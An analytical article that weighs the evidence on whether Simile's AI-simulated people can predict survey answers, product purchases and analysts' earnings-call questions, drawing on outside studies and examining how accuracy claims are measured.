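Average accuracy is of limited use to a client with one question, because accuracy varies so much between questions. Simile reportedly has a "confidence model" that predicts how accurate each simulation will be. If it works, it could be more useful than a few extra points of average accuracy, because a client could rely on the agents where predicted accuracy is high and pay for a human survey on the other questions.

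In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Park described a simpler way to gauge confidence in simulations of events that can end in very different ways, such as elections. Simile can run the simulation 100 times, count how often each outcome occurs, and resample the runs to estimate how stable those counts are.

Running a simulation 100 times shows whether its results are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. If every agent is a little too fond of new technology, all 100 runs may predict success for a gadget that real customers will ignore. A confidence model has to learn from past simulations for which the real answers are known. One could test it by taking all the simulations it rated as, say, within 0.05 of the truth, asking people the same questions, and counting how many simulations were that close. A client would want to see that count before relying on the rating.

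### The Columbia mega-study

The most thorough outside test of this kind of agent is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by Columbia Business School. The team built agents of real Americans from their answers to 500 questions. The questions covered personality, economic preferences, reasoning ability and reactions to prices, and took people almost two and a half hours to answer. The team gave all of a person's answers to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which then predicted how that person would respond to something new.

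The team ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, from willingness to share an article to interest in applying for a job. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so their results couldn't have been in the model's training data. The 1,052-person study used experiments from published work, whose results could have been in the training data.

The agents averaged 74.8 percent accuracy on the same measure as in the study of 210 experiments, while random answers scored 62.9 percent. Agents given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as agents given all 500 answers. The extra detail also didn't improve estimates of the population's average answer. Those estimates were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues say is about as accurate as asking roughly ten people.

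The detail did help the agents tell people apart. For each outcome, the researchers correlated the agents' answers with those of the people they represented. The average correlation was 0.197, which is low but higher than with demographics alone. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. A conventional statistical model needed the real answers of about 180 participants in each new study to do as well, and even with 650 it stayed below 0.29. Some answers in a one-off study may be unpredictable from anything the person said before.

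This 0.2 can't be compared directly with the much higher correlations in the founders' paper because they measure different things. Park and colleagues computed correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues computed them across people for each question. An agent that predicts only the typical answer to each question can do well on the first measure, since nearly everyone agrees that honesty is good and few people enjoy traffic. To do well on the second, it has to predict how different people's answers to the same question differ.

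Peng and colleagues also found several biases:

- The agents' answers varied less than people's on 94 percent of outcomes.
- They trusted other people more, and more often gave the socially desirable answer.
- They were more comfortable with technology. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive.
- They knew too much, and tended to answer factual questions perfectly.
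- They were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views.

Each of these could mislead a business. If agents underestimate how intrusive people find targeted advertising, a company could launch a campaign that annoys its customers. Agents that have data on every fee in the market would be bad at predicting whether a price list will confuse people.

In an earlier test from the same project, these agents had a normalized accuracy of 88 percent, measured relative to people's own consistency, on questions held back from the original survey. That is slightly better than the founders' 85 percent, although the two teams scored answers differently. In the new studies, the same kind of agents achieved a correlation of only 0.2. High normalized accuracy on familiar surveys therefore doesn't show that agents can predict well how a particular person will react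 to something new.

### Verasight, Pew and Bain

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, tried to build the best simulated poll it could. It has a commercial reason to want simulated polls to do badly, but it published its questions, prompt and errors. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments, the last of which used 1,000 agents. Each agent was based on an anonymous person in US census data. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 survey respondents predicted that person's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely the person was to choose each answer to 16 political questions.

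The average error was 6.6 percentage points per answer option. It was 1.8 points for the vote for Congress and 2.1 for approval of President Trump, close to the difference you would expect from a second human poll. But pollsters ask those questions constantly, so a simulation adds little. The errors were much larger on less familiar subjects, and largest on how much people had heard about US strikes on Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

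Multiplying Verasight's average error by the number of answer options and halving the result gives the total variation distance. The table gives the converted figures for six of the questions.

| Question | Answer options | Average error (points) | Distance | Below 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 0.13 | Yes |
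| Higher taxes on corporations and the rich | 6 | 6.1 | 0.18 | No |
| Federal budget priorities | 4 | 11.0 | 0.22 | No |
| Awareness of strikes on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 0.32 | No |

Ten of the 16 questions fall below Park's threshold, and so does the average for all 16, which is about 0.14. Morris and colleagues looked at the same results and concluded that such agents can't replace respondents. Much of the disagreement between companies that sell simulations and their critics may be about how much error each side will accept.

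The agents were less accurate for groups than for the whole country, because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out in the national results. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, as the agents' answers for both parties were too close to an even split. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt made most answers less accurate, because the agents began to follow the news summary and stopped differing from one another.

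Verasight's agents did worse outside politics. In an earlier experiment with 52 questions on subjects such as health, education and technology, their average error was 14.5 points. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research* gives an average error of 19.8 points in a separate consumer test. Adding information about people's related behavior cut some of those errors roughly in half, which is encouraging for Simile's plan to use clients' records.

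The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit that runs its own large surveys, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The agents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously, according to a chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026). Verasight's agents, by contrast, had made the parties too similar. Because different systems err in opposite directions, a client can't apply one standard correction to simulated results for subgroups.

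Some of the outside evidence is positive. Bain & Company, a consultancy separate from Simile's investor Bain Capital Ventures, built 1,500 agents from past survey respondents and had them repeat a conjoint study, in which people choose between versions of a product so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters to them. Bain's *synthetic customers earn their stripes* reports that the agents reproduced about 90 percent of the key outcomes. The task was commercially realistic, and the agents had not seen the study's answers. But the 90 percent depends on which outcomes count as key and how close a match has to be, and Bain has an interest in selling such work. *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, from the German market research institute NIM, is less favorable. Its personalized agents rated brands higher than real respondents did, and their ratings varied less.

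### Which findings apply to Simile's agents?

None of these teams tested Simile's product, and some of their problems may not affect it. Verasight had to guess its agents' politics, and those guesses alone differed from the real distributions by about 3.6 points, whereas Simile can ask people directly. Pew's and Verasight's results are mostly about politics, where the Columbia agents were also weak, while Simile's customers mostly ask about products.

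The Columbia agents are a closer comparison because they represent real people who supplied a lot of information about themselves. In Columbia's tests, that information did not improve accuracy over demographics alone, whereas in the founders' study it clearly did. One likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. The founders' attitude survey covers many of the same topics as a life story. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Someone's life story is much less likely to reveal what they think of a snack that doesn't exist yet. For concept tests, Columbia's new studies are probably the better guide.

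Park and colleagues also checked their own agents for distortions that the Columbia team had described. An agent given only demographics agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with a generic agent, given no information about that person, 75 percent of the time. An agent given an interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the generic agent 64 percent. So rich data can make an agent more like the individual than like the generic agent, and the Columbia team's criticism on this point applies much less to Simile if it collects data of similar quality.

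The other distortions remained, though some shrank. The spread of the agents' answers rose from 70 percent to 87 percent of the human spread, so they would still underestimate how many customers love or hate a product. They still exaggerated experimental effects about fivefold. A client could perhaps trust them to predict which of two messages works better, but not how much better, and even the first is based on only five experiments. The agents' excessive rationality in the economic games did not improve.

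The evidence on less educated customers is thin. The Columbia agents were less accurate for them, and only 2.3 percent of the founders' participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 percent. A retailer that serves the whole country would need to check the agents' accuracy for this group separately. Recruiting more people would help, but Verasight's experience suggests that adding agents doesn't correct an error they all share.

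Simile's strongest reply is that it trains its own models, while most of these tests used general ones. The revised founders' study offers some support. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on participants' own answers, and gave it their interviews and surveys. Across eight measures of distortion, it closed a median of 69 percent of the gap between demographic agents and human answers, against 53.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 with the same information. The training data came from the same study as the test, so a new product or setting would be harder. On the economic games, the agents went from too rational to too generous after training, and the trained model predicted nearly the same choice for everyone.

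## Can it predict which products customers will buy?

The public evidence comes almost entirely from systems other than Simile's. It suggests that agents are better at ranking product ideas than at forecasting how many units will sell. "Predicting what people will buy" can mean either of these tasks, or a third that lies between them. A company with 20 ideas for a new toothpaste might want to know:

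- which ideas customers like best, so that it can drop the others
- what share of customers would say they would buy a particular toothpaste, which researchers call purchase intent
- how many tubes it will sell

Ranking is the easiest task because an error that affects every idea equally doesn't change their order. If the agents overstate their interest in all 20 toothpastes by the same amount, the best one still ranks first, although every estimate of purchase intent is too high. Forecasting sales is the hardest because sales also depend on things customers can't report, such as how many shops will stock the toothpaste and what rivals will charge.

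Simile's everyday work is mostly ranking options and estimating purchase intent. Park told Sequoia Capital that customers ask about product launches, marketing and pricing. They usually start with concept tests. He also envisions testing a thousand ideas on a thousand groups, which is another ranking task. His larger ambitions are closer to sales forecasting. For example, a carmaker could find out whether a successful electric model would make its other cars look dated and reduce its total sales.

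Testing a thousand ideas at once is more likely than testing ten to produce a top scorer that leads only by chance. Suppose all 1,000 ideas are equally good, and the agents' estimates of purchase intent are typically off by 5 percentage points in either direction. The top-scoring idea will then look about 16 points better than average from error alone. Splitting the results into a thousand groups makes such flukes much more likely, so a company would need to check the apparent winners with real people.

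### The gap between saying and doing

Market researchers call the difference between what people say and what they do the say-do gap. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) explains that cost, opportunity and the wish to look good affect people's words and actions differently, and that the gap widens when acting is costly. It also cites early evidence that simulated people are too consistent. Their beliefs about a piece of content almost perfectly predicted whether they would share it, while in real people the link was only moderate. Simulated customers with the same flaw would buy the products they say they like more reliably than real customers do.

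Simile tries to close the gap with data on behavior. Park told Latent Space that a choice counts as behavior when the stakes are real, so participants in some of Simile's online-store experiments receive whatever they buy. Someone answering a survey may pick the organic shampoo to make a good impression, but they have more reason to pick the one they want if they will have to use it.

This is a sensible design, but it has limits. Park doesn't say whether participants spend their own money. If Simile gives them a budget that they can spend only in its store, they may choose honestly between two shampoos, but they can't choose to keep the money, as most shoppers do when they pass most products. The store also can't deliver a product that nobody has made yet, so for a new concept Simile has to extrapolate from choices among existing products. The founders' agents, which learned from interviews,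 did no better than a simple average at predicting choices in games played for money. That result is a good reason to collect this kind of data, but Simile hasn't yet shown publicly how much it helps.

### The Colgate-Palmolive study

The closest published evidence on concept tests comes from PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive. They simulated shoppers by prompting GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with facts such as a person's age and income. They didn't use interviews or Simile's system.

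*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys from a large personal-care company. Each survey showed 150 to 400 Americans a slide about one hypothetical product and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy it. In total, 9,300 people answered.

When the researchers asked the models for a number, the models usually chose 3, whereas most people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers got more realistic answers by letting the simulated shoppers reply in words and then converting the words into ratings:

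1. The simulated shopper writes a short reaction to the product.
2. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how similar the reaction is to five reference sentences. Each sentence stands for one rating, from very unlikely to buy to very likely.
3. The researchers subtract the lowest of the five similarity scores from all five, then scale the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

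With invented numbers, similarity scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.64 for ratings 1 to 5 would become 0, 5, 20, 40 and 35 percent, so the shopper's reaction is mostly a 4 or a 5 and averages 4.05. The researchers repeated the conversion with six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 means the simulated and human ratings have the same distribution.

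The study's headline result, that the method achieved 90 percent of human reliability, describes how well GPT-4o ranked the 57 products. The researchers repeatedly split each human panel in half at random and compared the two halves' average ratings across all the products. The correlation between the halves was roughly 0.8. The correlation between GPT-4o's averages and the human averages was 0.72, which is 90 percent of 0.8. The figure doesn't mean that the model guessed 90 percent of people's answers, and nobody in the study bought anything. Like normalized accuracy, it can exceed 100 percent. A simulation that gave every product's true average would score about 112 percent.

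The ranking is still impressive because the products were hard to tell apart, with average ratings clustered tightly around 4.0. A conventional statistical model, trained on half the surveys and given each product's category and price tier, achieved only 65 percent, against 88 percent for GPT-4o on the same test. GPT-4o must have found useful information in the descriptions themselves.

A simulated panel can produce realistic-looking ratings but rank products poorly. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic facts from Gemini's prompts, the similarity between the simulated and human rating distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and the average simulated rating was 3.9, almost the same as the human average. But Gemini's ranking score fell from 91 percent to 16 percent, and it reached only 50 percent even with the most favorable set of reference sentences. The simulated shoppers, like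 the real ones, liked nearly everything, so the distributions matched even though the simulated answers barely depended on the product.

Simile's usual measure, total variation distance, has the same weakness. If people rate most products similarly, a simulation can score well on each one by giving it the typical human distribution, yet rank the products no better than chance. A client choosing between ideas therefore needs to know how well the agents have ranked past ideas, as well as how closely their answers matched people's.

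The researchers adjusted the reference sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. It also reproduced differences by age and income much better than differences by gender, region or ethnicity, which is a problem for anyone who wants results for a thousand groups. NIM's study of digital twins is a partial outside check. The twins agreed with real consumers on about 79 percent of brand choices, according to *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026). The conversion method made the twins' ratings more realistic, but the ratings were still too positive and too similar to each other.

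### Why not just run advertisements?

When Sonya Huang suggested Facebook ads as an alternative, Park defended simulation by citing its scale and representativeness. He added that many customers struggle to reach the people they care about.

Advertisements have drawbacks. They reveal unannounced products to competitors, and Facebook's software may show two advertisements to different kinds of people, which makes the click counts hard to compare. Many people who click also never buy. But Park's two arguments need closer examination.

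Simulation lets a company try more ideas, but adding more agents soon helps little. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shopify system in which agents browse two versions of an online shop. With 50 agents, the system correctly predicted which version did better 67 percent of the time. Using 300 agents raised that to 73 percent, and going up to 700 added little.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) points out that a simulated panel can contain the wrong customers, or give the wrong answers for the right ones. A company can give young city dwellers less weight if a panel has too many of them, but if the agents also overstate how much young city dwellers want the product, reweighting won't correct that. Park's reply about representativeness addresses only the first error. Tigre and Souto also checked the Columbia team's digital twins. For the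 whole sample, they found no failure on the pricing questions they tested, but the twins did not meet their standard for trust on targeted subgroups or behavioral tasks.

The most direct test of Park's reply compares agents with real marketing experiments. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), by Hut and Masoero of Amazon, used 67 past comparisons from a large online retailer. In each comparison, the retailer had shown some customers one version of a marketing message and others another, and counted clicks. The researchers built 1,000 agents per comparison, each from the profile of a customer who had taken part, and showed each agent both versions.

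The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70 percent of the time. Always predicting that the new version would win would have been right 57 percent of the time, or in about nine fewer comparisons. Since the agents also leaned towards predicting success, Hut and Masoero don't consider the result clear evidence of skill. But the messages were so similar that a single real experiment couldn't reliably pick the better one either. If the retailer had repeated an experiment, the second result would have agreed with the first about the direction only 69 percent of the time.

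The agents also predicted effects that were much too large. Park told a Latent Space host that simulation is useful because people can often guess the direction of an effect but struggle to judge its size. But the founders' own agents exaggerated effects about fivefold, so size currently looks like a weakness of such systems, though perhaps a fixable one. When Hut and Masoero used customers' earlier clicks to correct the agents in 16 of the comparisons, the squared error fell by a factor of about 77. A client with similar records could make the same kind of correction.

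Shopify's agents did better. Across 50 shops that had tested a redesign on real visitors, they correctly predicted 77 percent of the time whether the redesign would lead more or fewer visitors to put something in their cart. The correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.55. Li and colleagues chose shops whose two versions looked substantially different, which probably made the task easier than comparing two similar messages. They also gave the agents profiles based on each shop's own visitors. When they removed these profiles and told the agents only which product to look for, accuracy fell to 51 percent, no better than guessing. This supports Simile's plan to use clients' records of behavior.

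If a company can safely advertise two finished products, real clicks are better evidence than a simulation. Simulated agents make more sense when the company has hundreds of rough ideas, or when the product is secret.

### Tests against real purchases

A few studies compare simulated shoppers with sales records. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) built simulated versions of American households from 39 weeks of their supermarket purchases. The simulated shoppers planned trips and chose products from pictures of shelves. The researchers then compared their baskets with what the real households bought in the following 14 weeks. On average, a product category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1 percent of the household's later trips. When the basket was simply copied from one of the household's own earlier trips, the figure was 28.8 percent. For a shop with good loyalty-card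 data, the AI therefore added almost nothing to this forecast.

The simulation was more useful when the researchers withheld each household's records. Given a description of the household and the average habits of its age group, the simulated shoppers reproduced some of the differences between groups, such as those with high and low incomes. The correlation with the real differences was low, at 0.25 to 0.30, but about twice what a statistical model trained on 383 households achieved. In Taiwanese data, customers who lived far from the store bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the simulation predicted 1.30.

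The simulated shoppers' sensitivity to price fell between two estimates for real shoppers, but those estimates are too far apart for this to show that a company could use the simulation to set prices. Economists measure price sensitivity by elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1 percent. The simulated shoppers' elasticity was -1.09, which lies between the -0.70 that Kim and colleagues give for items at Walmart and the average of -2.62 across published studies. A 10 percent price rise would increase revenue by about 2 percent at an elasticity of -0.70 and cut it by about 19 percent at -2.62.

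Kim and colleagues also found two biases that could ruin a test of new packaging. When shelf pictures had letter labels, the models were more likely to choose whichever product was labeled A, and in the worst case the label multiplied its odds of being chosen by 8.8. The models also favored products near the top of the picture, more strongly than people do. Researchers can measure and remove both effects, but a company that showed each design only once could mistake the effect of its label or position for a preference for the design.

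Forecasting how many units will sell seems to require real sales data. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) used online sales of 100 trouser products from the fashion chain H&M. They divided customers into 50 types and asked GPT-5-mini how likely each type was to buy each product at various prices. They then used past sales to estimate the mix of customer types and to correct the model's probabilities without changing their order. For example, if the model gave a shopper a 20 percent chance of buying one product and a 30 percent chance of buying another, the correction might lower these to 1 and 1.7 percent. The corrected simulation predicted sales better overall than the other models they compared it with.

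A pricing exercise in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) shows what can happen without such a correction. At two of the costs tested, an untrained language model chose 300 yuan, the same price as the most profitable method. But it predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month at that price, while real people's survey answers implied 0.317. A company that trusted the model would have set a reasonable price but ordered almost four times as much stock as the survey answers suggested it needed. The survey figure is itself based on what people said about their shopping, not on recorded sales.

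A new product has no past sales to learn from, so the best a company can do is correct the agents using data on similar products and then run a small trial. Developers of such systems seem to expect this. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes the simulated store that Kim and colleagues used. A fast program narrows down many shop layouts, and AI shoppers judge those that remain. The software also includes tools for planning trials in real shops.

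### What a good ranking is worth

Maier and colleagues similarly recommend screening new product ideas with simulations and testing the most promising ones with human panels. The savings depend on how well the agents rank ideas.

As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which ten would earn $1 million each and the rest nothing. A field test costs $100,000 per idea and always identifies the winners. If the company field-tests ten ideas at random, it will find one winner on average and break even, earning $1 million and spending $1 million on tests. The table shows the average result if it instead asks agents to rank all 100 ideas and field-tests the top ten, assuming that the agents' scores and the ideas' true quality both follow a bell curve.

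| Correlation between agents' scores and true quality | Winners among the ten tested | Profit after field tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | 1.0 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | $0.7 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $2.2 million |
| 0.7 | 4.7 | $3.7 million |
| 1 (perfect) | 10.0 | $9.0 million |

Agents don't need to be very accurate to be worth using. With a correlation of 0.5, the company finds three times as many winners as it would by chance. But if the simulation costs $1 million, the company loses money at a correlation of 0.2. The benefit also depends on how the company already chooses ideas. If its product managers can rank them with a correlation of 0.5 from experience, equally accurate agents add little unless their predictions reflect things the managers miss.

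The 0.7 correlation in the Colgate-Palmolive result was with what people said, not what they bought, so it doesn't place agents in the row for 0.7. Suppose survey ratings have a 0.6 correlation with real sales, another invented number, and the agents' ratings contain no information about sales beyond what the surveys would reveal. The agents' correlation with sales is then 0.7 times 0.6, or 0.42, and the company finds about 2.8 winners instead of 4.7. In this example, the say-do gap costs the company almost $2 million.

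Even at 0.7, the agents' ranking screens out more than half of the winning ideas, and the company never finds out because it tests only the top-ranked ones. To check the ranking, it could also field-test a few randomly chosen low-ranked ideas each time. If these succeed about as often as the top-ranked ideas over several rounds, the ranking isn't worth paying for.

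## Can it predict the questions analysts will ask on an earnings call?

Simile can probably predict some of the questions, because many are easy to guess. It claims to predict eight out of ten, but nobody outside the company can check that. This should be one of the easiest uses to test, because the call's transcript soon shows what the analysts asked, but Simile still hasn't published a test.

### How companies prepare

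Executives can script their opening remarks on an earnings call, but not the questions that follow. In an interview for the brokerage Interactive Brokers, James Yendrey calls the question session "the unscripted truth" because it shows how managers think under pressure. Companies usually release their results about an hour before the call, so analysts have time to look for weak spots.

Everything-PR's trade guide, *The Earnings Call Communications Playbook* (2026), sets out a 21-day preparation schedule. Malik (2026), in *Best AI Tools for Earnings Call Preparation for IR Teams*, says investor relations staff should finish their preparation with a book of likely questions and approved answers. Malik's company, AllMind, sells software for this job.

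Each entry in the book covers one theme. If a retailer's sales rose but its profit margin fell, the entry would contain the likely question about margins, the reason to expect it, an approved answer and the public document that supports the answer. It would also contain the likely follow-up, because an executive who handles the first question well may accidentally reveal an unpublished forecast when answering the second.

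A company that expects a difficult question can prepare an answer or address the subject in its opening remarks. S&P Global's *Questioning the Answers* (2025) used language models to score 192,000 calls, partly on how well the opening remarks covered what analysts later asked. S&P Global reasons that when analysts raise a subject missing from the remarks, executives may have overlooked or avoided it.

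A forecast is harder to judge when executives address the predicted questions in advance. If the agents predict a question about a factory closure and the chief executive explains the closure in the opening remarks, analysts may ask about something else. Anyone comparing the forecast with the transcript would then count a useful prediction as a miss.

The share of questions predicted is also a poor measure of a forecast's value. Suppose analysts ask ten questions on a call. Eight are routine and the company has answers ready, but the other two would catch the finance chief unprepared. A forecast of only the eight routine questions would score 80 percent but would barely help the company prepare. One that included both surprises and four routine questions would be much more useful, even though it would score only 60 percent.

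### How Simile simulates a call

An earnings call requires a multi-agent simulation, in which agents respond to one another. Park described Simile's version in a February 2026 interview with the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), Simile simulates the individual analysts, predicts their questions, and models how the CEO and CFO might reply. It then simulates the rest of the conversation, and the company holding the call can try out different answers in private.

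For example, the finance chief could answer a question about falling margins with a general assurance in one run and a detailed breakdown of costs in the next. If the agents ask three skeptical follow-up questions after the assurance and none after the breakdown, the breakdown is probably the better answer, provided the agents react as the real analysts would.

An earnings call is a good place to start with multi-agent simulation because it involves perhaps a dozen people who speak in turn, and many of the analysts have asked questions in public for years. Simulating a market is much harder. One of the Latent Space hosts worried about the cost of letting thousands of agents talk to thousands of others.

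It is unclear what Simile uses to build the analysts' agents. It normally interviews the people it simulates, but analysts may not want to help a company anticipate their questions, and Simile hasn't said that any have taken part. It may rely on analysts' past questions and published research, in which case the founders' results for agents built from two-hour interviews wouldn't apply. Simile's general training data doesn't seem likely to help much either. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg reported in February that it consisted of past transactions, journal articles about behavioral experiments, and interviews with hundreds of people about their lives.

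Park told TBPN that training a general model on call transcripts gives only surface-level predictions. This may be true, but he has not published a comparison.

The simulated executives' replies can also be inaccurate. A working paper by Baj, Boyson and colleagues, summarized by the investment firm Alpha Architect, measures how far executives' real answers differ in meaning from a language model's answers to the same questions. The measure is useful only if those answers differ, so a general model is probably a poor stand-in for a particular chief executive. A client can avoid this problem by having the real executives answer the simulated analysts.

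Simile's ability to compare alternative answers may be more valuable than its list of questions, but it is harder to verify. A company gives only one answer on the real call, and the transcript can't show how analysts would have reacted to another. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) addresses a similar problem by using statistical models to predict analysts' expectations and how much their forecasts disagree. Adding the text of calls to numerical stock data markedly improved the predictions. The study then changed the language of the transcripts, one narrative at a time, and treated the resulting change in the prediction as the effect of the wording. This suggests that executives' phrasing carries information beyond the numbers, but the estimated effects are also predictions, because no real analyst heard the altered versions.

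Simile could run a partial check by showing the agents a real call up to the end of one answer, having them predict the next question, and repeating this for every answer on the call. This would test whether the agents react correctly to the answers executives actually gave.

### Where "eight out of ten" comes from

Park is the source of every version of the claim, and all of them appeared within about two days of the launch:

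- SiliconANGLE, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the model correctly forecast eight out of ten questions "on a simulated call".
- TBPN Digest reported that Simile predicts eight out of ten actual questions on average.
- Observer reported that Simile can predict about 80 percent of the questions analysts ultimately ask. It cited the same TBPN interview, so it doesn't add independent support.

If Simile got eight out of ten questions right on a single call, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. If eight out of ten was its average over 50 such calls, that range would narrow to within about 4 points of 80 percent, or somewhat wider if some calls are much easier to predict than others. "Simulated call" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a rehearsal that Simile later compared with the real call, or a call that took place only in simulation, in which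 case it is unclear what "correctly" means.

Simile has not said how many calls it tested, how many questions it predicted for each, what it counted as a match, or whether it made the predictions before the calls took place. Any of these details could make the result much less impressive.

A company can advertise that its system predicted eight of the ten questions analysts asked, whether the system listed ten questions or 40. But those eight are 80 percent of the shorter list and only 20 percent of the longer one, and executives who rehearse the longer list will prepare 32 answers they don't need.

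The long list might not require any skill. If analysts raised ten of 50 equally likely subjects on a call, a list of 40 picked at random would cover eight of the ten on average. A random list of ten would cover two on average, and eight or more only about once in 290,000 attempts.

**What counts as a match.** Suppose an analyst asks, "How much of the fall in gross margin came from tariffs, and when will higher prices make up for it?" A system that predicted "What is happening to margins?" got the subject right, but the company could have expected that question without AI. Predicting the tariff question would have been more helpful. Malik points out that questions about prices and margins may have the same cause but need different evidence in the answer, so a loose match may leave the executive with the wrong answer prepared.

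Even counting the questions is difficult. *Modeling financial analysts' decision making* (2019) describes a 2016 Google call on which one analyst asked six distinct questions in a single turn. If ten analysts each ask three questions and the system predicts one question from each of eight analysts, its success rate is 80 percent when counted by analyst but only 27 percent when counted by question.

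If Simile tested its system on old calls, the underlying language model may have already been trained on the transcripts or on news articles about them. A less obvious leak occurs when software selects the parts of the opening remarks most relevant to the real questions, then prompts a model to write questions about those parts. The selection itself reveals much of what the analysts asked. *When Does "Post-Call" Begin?* (2026) concerns what information earnings-call benchmarks should treat as available, and when.

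Even in a fair test, the result depends on what information Simile starts with. Predicting the questions three weeks before the call from public documents is harder than predicting them the night before with the unpublished results and the draft remarks. A client would probably want both predictions, but Simile would need to report their accuracy separately.

Simile could largely settle this question without revealing anything about its clients. It could choose 50 listed companies, publish ten predicted questions for each before their calls, and have judges who don't know where the predictions came from compare them with the transcripts. The judges should also score a simpler list of predicted questions.

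### What would a simple list score?

A company can write a decent list of questions without simulating anyone. Malik recommends looking at five things:

- questions that analysts repeated, or didn't get a full answer to, on earlier calls
- changes in the results or in guidance, the company's own forecast of future results
- differences between the company's account and what outsiders expect
- subjects that analysts recently raised with competitors
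- new risks, acquisitions or changes in how the company operates

For the retailer, this would produce last quarter's questions plus a few about margins, guidance and tariffs. A fair test would compare Simile's predicted questions with a list like this of the same length.

The simple list might do well, for two reasons. The 2019 study notes that the analysts who ask questions on a call are a selected group, so the company may have a good idea of who will speak. Analysts also have some incentive to stay close to their peers. Walton College's *Asking the Right Questions Can Shape Markets* describes research in which analysts tended to issue recommendations in line with others', and inexperienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs when their forecasts were bolder. The same caution may make their questions more conventional, though that research concerned forecasts and recommendations.

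Simile's claim means little without the score a simple list of likely questions would get on the same calls, and none of the published accounts gives one. A score of eight out of ten closes 75 percent of the gap to a perfect forecast if the list covers two questions, half if it covers six, and a third if it covers seven. In the last case, the client is paying for one extra correct question per call.

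That extra question could still be worth paying for if nobody else would have thought of it. *How do analysts gather information about the firms they follow* measures how unique each analyst's questions are and tests whether analysts who ask more unusual questions are more likely to revise their forecasts after the call. Simile could use a similar measure to report its success on routine and unusual questions separately. Simulating individual analysts should help most with the unusual ones, since a list of last quarter's subjects wouldn't include a concern that only one analyst has.

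Language models have been tested on this task before. In *Generating Multiple Questions from Presentation Transcripts*, Juan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave models the executives' presentations and had them write several questions that analysts might ask. The questions were more accurate and more varied when the system first picked out the presentation's key points. This was a pilot study with older models, and today's would probably do better. Researchers in this field usually score a generated question by how closely its wording or meaning resembles a real one, and those scores can't be converted into how many questions out of ten a model predicted.

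### Do mistakes build up during the conversation?

When Simile simulates a whole call, each predicted question or reply influences the next. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked Park whether errors accumulate when one imperfect agent talks to another. Park said it depends on whether the simulation converges or diverges.

A converging simulation ends up in roughly the same place despite small errors along the way. Park's example is a network of people, or of web pages, in which a few hubs always end up with far more connections than the rest. The agents can make mistakes about individual links, and the mistakes can compound, but hubs will still form as long as the agents behave enough like people.

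In a diverging simulation, a small difference early on can change the outcome. Park compares this to asking whether the First World War was inevitable. When Simile repeats such a simulation, Park wants clients to see what led to each outcome, as well as how often it occurred, so that they can prepare for it.

A little arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Suppose each exchange in a conversation adds one unit of error:

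- If each exchange also removes half of the error that came before it, the total never rises above two units.
- If nothing removes earlier errors, the total after ten exchanges is ten units.
- If each exchange makes the earlier error a fifth larger, the total after ten exchanges is about 26 units.

An earnings call probably contains all three kinds of exchange. An analyst worried about debt will ask about it almost regardless of what the chief executive told the previous analyst, which makes the simulation more like the real call again. But if the simulated finance chief wrongly hints that the company may sell a division, the next four analysts may ask about a sale that nobody would have mentioned on the real call.

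The subjects of a call should therefore be easier to predict than the course of the conversation. If the simulation has a 90 percent chance of getting each exchange right when all the earlier ones were right, it has a 43 percent chance of getting eight in a row. In Park's network example, the simulation reliably shows that hubs will form, but not which pages will become hubs. Similarly, a simulated call may show that analysts will press the company about margins, but not who will ask first or how the executives will respond.

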